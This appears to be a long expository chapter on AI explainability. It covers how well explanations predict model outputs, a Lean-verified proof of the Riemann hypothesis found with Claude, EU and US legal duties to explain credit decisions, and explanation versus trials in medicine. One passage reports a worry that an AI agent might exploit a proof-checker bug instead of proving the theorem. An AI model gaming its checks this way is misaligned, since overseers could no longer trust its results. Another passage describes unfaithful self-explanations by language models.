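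Testing whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs is easy to get wrong, because an explanation can give away the answer. If the explanation for a film review highlights the word "wonderful", people can guess that the model rated the review as positive without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020) avoided this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* by separating learning from testing. People first predicted the model's outputs after seeing examples without explanations. They then studied examples with explanations and predicted again, on inputs that had none. The improvement between the two rounds measured how much they had learned from the explanations.

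Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on text and tables of data, and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME, which imitates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum, helped people with tables. Showing people a similar, typical example helped them predict the effect of changes to an input. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had earlier studied a system that answered questions about pictures, and they also found that the explanations then available did not make its answers easier to predict.

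Those explanations came from separate tools applied to small models. Language models write their own explanations, and *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same test to them. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, and the mismatch lowers the explanation's *precision*. The models of that time wrote explanations with low precision, and their more plausible explanations were no more precise. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make it any easier to predict.

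Newer results are mixed. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked models to alter an input so that their own answer would change. The models usually managed it, but with far larger changes than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they usually made one too small to change the answer. A loan applicant who got such advice from a bank's language model might raise her income by £2,000, apply again and still be refused.

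Mayne, Kang and colleagues were more encouraging in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They took 18 models, including versions of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, and used 7,000 altered inputs about health, business and ethics. Other language models predicted each model's answers, with and without its explanation of its answer to the original input. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

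gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.3, or 20%. Actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of its behaviour by other models, even stronger ones. This fits the other evidence that a model has some privileged access to its own workings. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading, and readers can't identify those from the text alone. The predictors were also language models, and people might learn more or less from the same explanations.

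Explanations that help with prediction can still be unfaithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but internally it combined a rough estimate of the sum with the last digit. Anyone who believed its description would still correctly predict its answer of 95, and its answers to most other easy sums. The two accounts differ mainly in which mistakes they predict. A prediction test can therefore catch a false explanation only if it includes cases where the true and false explanations predict different answers.

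The test also doesn't measure whether the model is right, so showing that an answer is correct is a separate task. For example, "All birds can fly" is an excellent explanation of a model that predicts penguins can fly.

### Showing that something is right and showing why

Mathematics separates the two more cleanly than any other subject. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. There was no paper to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

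Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a formal proof of the hypothesis as correct a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two of these programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

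Lean's developers had long recommended checking proofs with several independent programs. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that this no longer seemed enough because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who had just written one of the two verified checkers, has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

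No program can check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines of Lean. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers if n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

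A statement that is true but weaker than the real theorem is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 cases where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement carefully as part of Lean's standard mathematical library.

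With the statement settled, nobody has to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic. Rubinstein (2026) published the scripts for an independent check of all 175,187 files in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. The proof's validity doesn't depend on how Claude found it. The proof is a justification in the purest sense, and no explanation, however clear, offers the same security. Torres mentions that on the day Alpöge released the proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that was also meant to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

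### What the medallists wanted

Two months earlier, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that the purpose of mathematics is conceptual understanding rather than correct answers. They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems, but wrote that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for that understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights. Mathematicians then spent years giving talks and simplifying the result until a student could learn it from a textbook. When answers arrive faster than anyone can absorb them, a solution is no longer a sure sign of insight.

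The mathematician William Thurston took a similar view in 1994, describing the product of mathematicians' work as "human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

Understanding in this sense is not an account of causes. The Riemann hypothesis could not have been false if something had gone differently, so the usual counterfactual test has nothing to work on. Mathematicians want to know which ideas make the argument work and what else those ideas can prove. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) supplies a little of this. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function is zero, and puts all the important ones on a single line. Very roughly, the proof has three steps:

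1. It establishes an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers, across long stretches of the number line.
2. A zero to the right of the line would leave a trace in those sums that the limit rules out, so there are none on the right.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none on the left either.

This outline explains why a fact about sums of primes settles a question about zeros, which the certificate does not. It also shows that almost all the difficulty is in the first step. It doesn't explain how the proof obtains the limit, and the 17 million lines of Lean derive the limit without making the derivation any clearer.

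Rubinstein has written a longer guide, with the help of three AI systems, for people who know classical number theory. Two days after the proof came out, the guide had reached 265 pages. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. So at that point, the only complete proof was still one that mathematicians could not read.

Shortening the code may not make the proof much easier to understand. On November 25, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a new version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, that passed the same kinds of checks. The group's edition for people to read has 300,000 lines, which suggests that shortening a proof for a computer can make it harder for a person to follow.

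Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will not hold up over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. For example, the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may likewise take many mathematicians working together.

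The comparison is partly fair, but the people who wrote those thousands of pages understood the parts they wrote. Nobody had that understanding of the Riemann proof when it appeared. Part of the medallists' worry is also whether people will do the work of interpreting it, since interpreting a finished proof brings less credit than finding one. The Lean community ended its certificate by saying it looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas.

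People often have good reason to accept the certificate without an explanation. An engineer can use a theorem without knowing why it is true, much as a doctor may rely on a diagnostic tool that has done well in clinical trials. The explanation becomes necessary when something changes. A simulator can confirm that the robot arm's five steps will bring the sphere to its destination, and for that one task nobody needs to know why the first step is there. But if someone takes the cube out of the hand before the arm starts, a person or program needs the reason for the first release to tell that skipping it is safe.

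## Legal duties to explain automated decisions

A bank that refuses a loan may have a legal duty to explain why. In the European Union, people can ask how a computer reached an important decision about them. In the United States, lenders must give their main reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. These were the main duties as of December 2026:

| Rule | Who has to explain | To whom | What the explanation covers |
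|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation that makes an automated decision | The person affected, on request | How the system reached this decision, and why |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 for credit scoring) | The supplier of a high-risk AI system | The organisation that uses it | How the system works in general |
| AI Act, Article 86 (probably little practical effect before December 2027) | The organisation that uses the system | The person affected, on request | The system's role, and the main elements of the decision |
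| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender | The refused applicant | Why the lender refused |

None of these rules expressly requires anyone to state what would have changed the decision, but the EU's highest court has suggested that doing so may be enough under the GDPR.

### A right outside the binding text

The GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that national or EU law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

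That list of safeguards doesn't include an explanation. The words "obtain an explanation" appear only in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for the law. Judges use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital isn't binding by itself. Article 15 is binding and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but it doesn't mention explaining a particular decision either.

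Lawyers and computer scientists therefore disagreed about whether a right to an explanation existed. In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it would not. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted to put an explanation into the article, but the final text left it out, and that Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase about "logic" for information that organisations must provide when they collect data, before there is any decision to explain. On their reading, people could learn how a system worked in general but not why it had refused them.

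Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it. To contest a decision, a person must know enough about it to find a fault in it.

If the law requires only general information, a bank can send every applicant the same letter, saying that it considers income, missed payments and debt. An applicant still won't know which of the three counted against her.

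### The agency and the bank

The first of two important cases was about who has to provide the information. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had worked out her score. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, SCHUFA gave her only general information about the data it used and claimed the details were secret.

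SCHUFA also had a good argument that Article 22 did not apply to it, because it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. But if that argument succeeded, perhaps nobody would have to explain anything, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In its *SCHUFA* judgment (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. An agency whose scores are used this way therefore has to answer requests under Article 15. The law firm Bristows adds in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which protects people even if they never invoke it.

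An agency can still argue that a particular bank gave its score little weight. An applicant would find this hard to dispute because she doesn't know how the bank used the score. The Court also left it to the German court that had referred the case to decide whether a national exemption allows such scoring.

### A contract for ten euros a month

In the second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court settled what the answer has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay.

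CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already given her. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian court held that this was not enough. The judgment became final, but the agency sent nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city refused because it considered the agency's answer sufficient.

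CK sued again, and the court in Vienna noticed that the information the agency had given her, including a score, showed that her credit was very good. Yet the assessment the phone company received had apparently rated her unable to afford €10 a month. If so, the agency had given her a plausible explanation of a different result from the one used against her.

The court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included:

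- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the formula gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different people get the same value, for example an age band.

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule during the six months before and after hers. With that list, she could have checked whether the explanation was true.

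### What the Court required

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The court based this on Article 15, with support from recital 71.

Part of the Court's reasoning concerned the word "meaningful". The word used in the Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR suggests that the information must be useful, the Romanian suggests relevant, and the Spanish and Polish suggest important. In English and German, the word can also mean easy to understand. The Court decided that all these meanings apply together. Its more practical reason, close to the one Selbst and Powles had offered, was that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. On both points it followed its adviser in the case, Advocate General Richard de la Tour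 (2024).

The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, so a complete trace of a neural network's arithmetic would fail as an explanation even if it were accurate.

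The Court suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation proposed in 2017 by Wachter and colleagues, two of whom also denied that the right existed.

The ruling requires the agency to describe what it "actually" did, so a false explanation does not satisfy it. The Court applied this to CK's two conflicting results. If the phone company had received a different assessment from the one the agency described to her, she was entitled to the one the company received and to an explanation of how the agency had produced it.

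A counterfactual covers only some of the factors behind a decision, so a bank could truthfully write to an applicant that she would have got the loan with a smaller debt, even if her postcode was the main reason for the refusal. The bank should also list the postcode among the data it used, but she may not learn how much it counted. A stricter national court might require the bank to describe the effect of changing each piece of data, which the ruling allows.

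The Court added that complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining. This rule is demanding for a bank that uses a language model to assess loans, because the bank could not safely copy the model's explanation into its letter without testing it first. A bank that can't find out why its model refused someone is probably breaking the law if it relies on that model alone.

### Secrets go to the judge

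Credit agencies have an interest in keeping their formulas secret, since competitors could copy a published formula and applicants could game it. Courts used to give this interest great weight. In 2014, under the law that preceded the GDPR, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA did not have to disclose how it weighted the factors in a woman's credit score.

Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret. In CK's case, the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. An organisation that believes its explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

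This lets someone outside the company compare the explanation with the system, though the applicant herself may not be able to. The Court did not adopt the expert's proposal to give CK a year's worth of other scores, and it treated her right to check that her own data were correct as a separate matter. She can find out that the agency recorded the wrong address, but she will usually need a regulator or judge willing to check whether it described its formula correctly.

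### Proposals to change the GDPR

These rules may change because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council, also seemed reluctant. Their first compromise text appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

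The Council announced its agreed position on October 21, 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two will then negotiate. Until they agree on a final text, people keep the rights that the Court described.

### When a person signs the refusal

Banks often have an employee make the final decision after looking at a computer's recommendation. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so it may not cover a refusal made this way unless the bank draws strongly on someone else's automated score.

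The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers more of these cases. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, whose uses are listed in an annex and include assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act divides responsibility for explaining between two organisations.

Under Article 13, the supplier must design a high-risk system so that its users can interpret its output and use it properly. The supplier must also provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and any features that help explain its output. These instructions describe how the system works in general, but a refused applicant has no right to see them.

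Under Article 86, she can instead ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. She has this right if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, notes that the bank will need the supplier's instructions to prepare its explanation, because the supplier does not answer applicants itself.

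Article 86 does not contain the phrase "actually applied", which the Court used when interpreting a different law. A court would probably still hold that a false explanation isn't meaningful, but an employee could give one without realizing it. Suppose she sees a low score, refuses the loan and then looks through the file for a reason to write down. She settles on the applicant's short time in their job. The reason is plausible, and she may believe it, but she refused the loan because of the score. To explain the decision honestly, she would have to say how much she relied on the system, which she may not know.

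The right also does not apply where another EU law already provides it. If a computer alone refused the loan, the applicant would therefore normally rely on the GDPR.

### A right that arrived before its conditions

The start date of Article 86 is hard to state. The AI Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the general start date for its rules. In July 2026, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed much of the law on high-risk systems because the technical standards that suppliers need were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. The new date is December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

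The postponement covers Article 13, along with the rules that classify a system as high-risk. It doesn't mention Article 86, which is in a different part of the Act, so formally that right has applied since August 2026.

An applicant probably cannot use this right against a credit-scoring system before December 2027, although a court could disagree. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies credit-scoring systems as high-risk does not apply until then. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

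The exemption could matter for much longer than the delay. A bank may never have to provide explanations under Article 86 if it keeps an old scoring model unchanged, but it will have to if it replaces the model with a better one. The exemption covers a whole type of system, so a supplier can keep selling new copies of an old design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, August 2, 2030.

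### American lenders have to give reasons

The United States has had a narrower duty for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids discrimination in lending, a lender that refuses an applicant must either send its reasons with the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. Having to state reasons makes it harder for lenders to hide discrimination. The duty applies whether or not a computer was involved.

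Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives for denying credit to be specific and to include the principal ones. Citing "internal standards" or saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons in its official interpretation but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

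This duty requires a lender to tell an applicant why it made its decision, but very little else. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, so a plausible but false reason breaks the rule. The lender must disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short or how long would have been enough.

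Lenders can choose how to pick the principal reasons. The official interpretation describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons.

These methods can disagree even about the applicant refused under the simple loan formula used earlier. Suppose that people who barely pass have the same income as she does on average, but slightly fewer missed payments and about half the debt:

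| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, barely passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Missed payments | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Debt | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.16 | 0.14 |

If the bank gives two reasons, the first method produces income and missed payments, while the second produces debt and missed payments. Both letters would comply and be accurate, but they would give her different ideas about what to fix. The second method is arguably more useful because it compares her with people who narrowly got the loan.

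A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so a lender that uses one needs an attribution method to estimate how much each factor contributed to a decision. These methods often give conflicting results, and Regulation B doesn't prescribe a particular one.

### The withdrawn guidance

The CFPB issued two pieces of guidance on this problem. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders using complex algorithms, including AI, still had to give specific reasons, so a lender could not claim that its model was too complicated to explain.

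In September 2023, the CFPB (2023) released the second circular, on the sample letters attached to Regulation B. The letters include a checklist of common reasons, and a lender can tick those that apply. The CFPB warned that ticking a box was not enough if the printed reason did not accurately and specifically describe the real one. For example, a model might lower someone's score because of where she shops, and no box on the list would fit.

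The agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew together. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* that the agency reasoned that guidance that went beyond the law deserved no protection, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies.

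The duty to give reasons remains after the withdrawal, because the circulars only interpreted the statute and Regulation B, which are still in force. Appendix C to the regulation still provides that "proper use" of the sample forms satisfies this duty. It also provides that a lender can't comply by ticking the closest reason on the list if that wasn't the factor it used, which covers most of the second circular's content. Lenders lost a clear statement of how the agency would apply these rules to AI, and applicants may be worse off if lenders now feel less pressure to follow them.

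### What people receive

There is much less evidence about the explanations people get than about the ones they are entitled to. The two European cases are discouraging. SCHUFA answered with generalities, and Dun & Bradstreet sent CK an account that seemed to contradict the facts. CK's dispute was over a phone contract worth €120 a year, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian judgment in CK's favour. Few people would persist that long. But people go to court over bad answers, not good ones, so these cases can't show how common bad answers are.

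Jacob Dexe and colleagues collected a less selective sample for *Explaining Automated Decision-Making* (2022) by recruiting insurance customers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to ask 26 companies how they had set the customers' premiums. The researchers found shortcomings and omissions in the replies. They also found that differences between the language versions of the GDPR could lead companies to interpret the duty differently, a problem that the Court of Justice later resolved by combining the meanings. Companies may have improved since that ruling. Some may also have believed that they owed no explanation, because it was unclear whether setting a premium counted as an automated decision under Article 22.

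A study of this kind can show whether a reply is vague or incomplete, but not whether it is true, because the researchers see only the letter. CK's case became known because the agency's explanation described a customer with very good credit, although the phone company had just turned her down. She would have had no reason to doubt an equally false explanation for a bad score.

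## Medicine and aviation: explanation or tested performance

Doctors have long prescribed treatments that worked in trials, even when nobody could explain how. Many people still think medicine and aviation, above all other fields, should use only explainable AI, because mistakes in these fields can kill people.

### The asthma patients

The strongest case for explanation is the pneumonia example, in which asthmatic patients appeared unlikely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the mid-1990s research project it comes from. The project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one set of patients, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient, had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the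 probability that a model rates a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

The researchers still decided the networks were too risky to use on patients. They had also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data, mainly because hospitals usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. A hospital that followed the prediction would have sent patients with both conditions home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

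Measuring the model's accuracy could not reveal this, because the test patients came from the same records, and those with asthma had received intensive care too. A model that treated asthma as protective therefore predicted their survival correctly, and correcting the rule would probably have lowered its accuracy.

Nobody had seen the rule inside a neural network. The researchers assumed the networks had learned it because a simpler program had. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they didn't know what else might need correcting. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the rule, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

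Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a more accurate kind of readable model, called GA2M. It has the form

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

A doctor can look at each *f* as a curve or, for a pair of inputs, a coloured map. The model adds up the values of every *f*. A patient with a total of −2.2 has a 10% chance of dying. If a fast breathing rate adds 1 to that total, the chance rises to 23%.

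The researchers also tried the method on a much larger set of records, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These are the AUC scores:

| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

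GA2M found the asthma pattern again, and also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care. The rules from the 1990s had not included chest pain or heart disease, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the old neural network had learned about both. If the researchers had used the network after correcting only the asthma problem, it might still have sent some of these patients home.

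An expert can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. But the expert has to judge how high the new curve should be, because too few of these patients went without intensive care for the data to show it.

Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves in a readable model show correlations, which may not be causal, and that adding or removing an input would change some of them. The model for returning patients also has more than 4,000 terms, too many to examine one by one, so the researchers looked at the six that added most to the risk for each of three patients.

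### The case for testing instead

Medicine relies on many treatments that nobody fully understands. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods.

Doctors have also done harm by trusting explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but one trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A ended early because the people taking them were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than those who weren't.

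Critics of the demand for explanation conclude that a hospital should care most about how well a tool works. Choosing a readable tool that misses more tumours than an unreadable one would harm patients.

They also interpret the asthma case differently. The model correctly predicted who would die under the usual treatment, which was the only prediction its data could support. The mistake was to consider using it, untested, to predict who would die at home.

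That diagnosis seems fair, but testing the model for that purpose would have meant sending asthma patients home to see what happened, whereas doctors who read the rule could reject it without harming anyone. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that developers can discard a medically implausible model before it reaches a trial. They see no need to choose between trials and explanations, since a hospital can require both.

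The critics have a stronger case against explanations of single decisions. Cinà and colleagues report the view of Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues that explanation methods can help people examine a model in general, but can't show a doctor whether to trust its output for one patient. With scans, the usual method is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. If the colour falls on a kidney, a doctor will naturally assume that the model recognised the kidney, though the output may have depended on something else in the same place. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example in which the map of evidence that a picture showed a husky looked almost the same as the map for a flute.

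Some clinics already use heat maps to check AI readings of chest X-rays. A researcher who tested these maps concluded that they are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still describes explanation methods as unstable, inconsistent, only partly faithful and insufficiently tested in clinics.

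Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. A glucose level is meaningful on its own, so if an explanation picks out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor can consider whether that makes sense.

Ghassemi does want some openness. In a 2020 talk, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she argued that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because of the population it was trained on. She also wanted auditors to use explanations to look for flaws and biases.

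### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is at least as critical of such explanations. She recommends using readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. If a separate explanation always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. If the explanations are right 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which.

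Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A program called CORELS learned a much simpler model from data on one Florida county. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of these conditions:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
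- The person has more than three earlier offences.

This was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about each person. With so many entries to fill in, if staff get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

CORELS keeps its models short by searching for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a fourth rule only if this cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

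The comparison is less useful as evidence about neural networks. As Rudin notes, COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and people could probably read it if the company published it.

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on the same data. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct faults in the data.

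Newer comparisons mostly support her for tables whose columns have clear meanings, such as age or blood pressure. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tested a compact, readable method on 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial. Its average AUC was within 1.4 points of the best boosted trees, which had at least 14 times as many components. Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs), which build on the kind of model Caruana and colleagues used, did slightly better than the compact method. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBMs ranked ahead of XGBoost, a popular but unreadable method, on a set of problems that required predicting a number.

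A hospital still has to find the right readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 kinds on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient will die, no kind was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics gave little guidance on which to choose. A bad choice can perform far worse than the alternatives. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), XGBoost scored 0.974 out of 1 and a decision tree 0.932, but logistic regression scored only 0.358.

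Readable models lose more accuracy when the outcome depends on many facts in combination. Suppose a drug is dangerous only for patients who are old, have weak kidneys and take a second drug. A model that considers facts singly or in pairs can only approximate this. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes this weakness, and that deep neural networks generally perform best in fields where data is plentiful. A list of three rules cannot interpret an X-ray, for example. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have brought major gains in recognising images, though she thinks developers can make some of them partly readable without losing accuracy.

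Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. She also proposes a milder rule requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The milder rule is hard to object to, since a hospital ought to know how much accuracy it gains by giving up readability.

### When a trial is enough

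Unlike a computer-checked proof, which covers every case, a trial covers only cases like those it tested, so its results are most useful for a narrow task that stays the same. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a tool that speeds up image reconstruction. Such a tool may not need to explain anything, but one that predicts complications may need to if doctors are supposed to evaluate its reasons.

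But conditions often change. Rudin describes a network that learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on X-rays from portable machines. Hospitals tend to use these machines for patients too ill to move, so the word can help predict disease, but only while a hospital keeps using them that way. Ghassemi worried about pandemics, when a model may start giving wrong predictions before anyone updates it. During the 2018 California wildfires, a commercial model that Google used rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people found their cars covered in ash. Rudin complains that the public will never learn why the model was wrong.

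Using a model can also change the conditions it depends on. The pneumonia networks were accurate only while doctors ignored them and kept sending asthma patients to intensive care.

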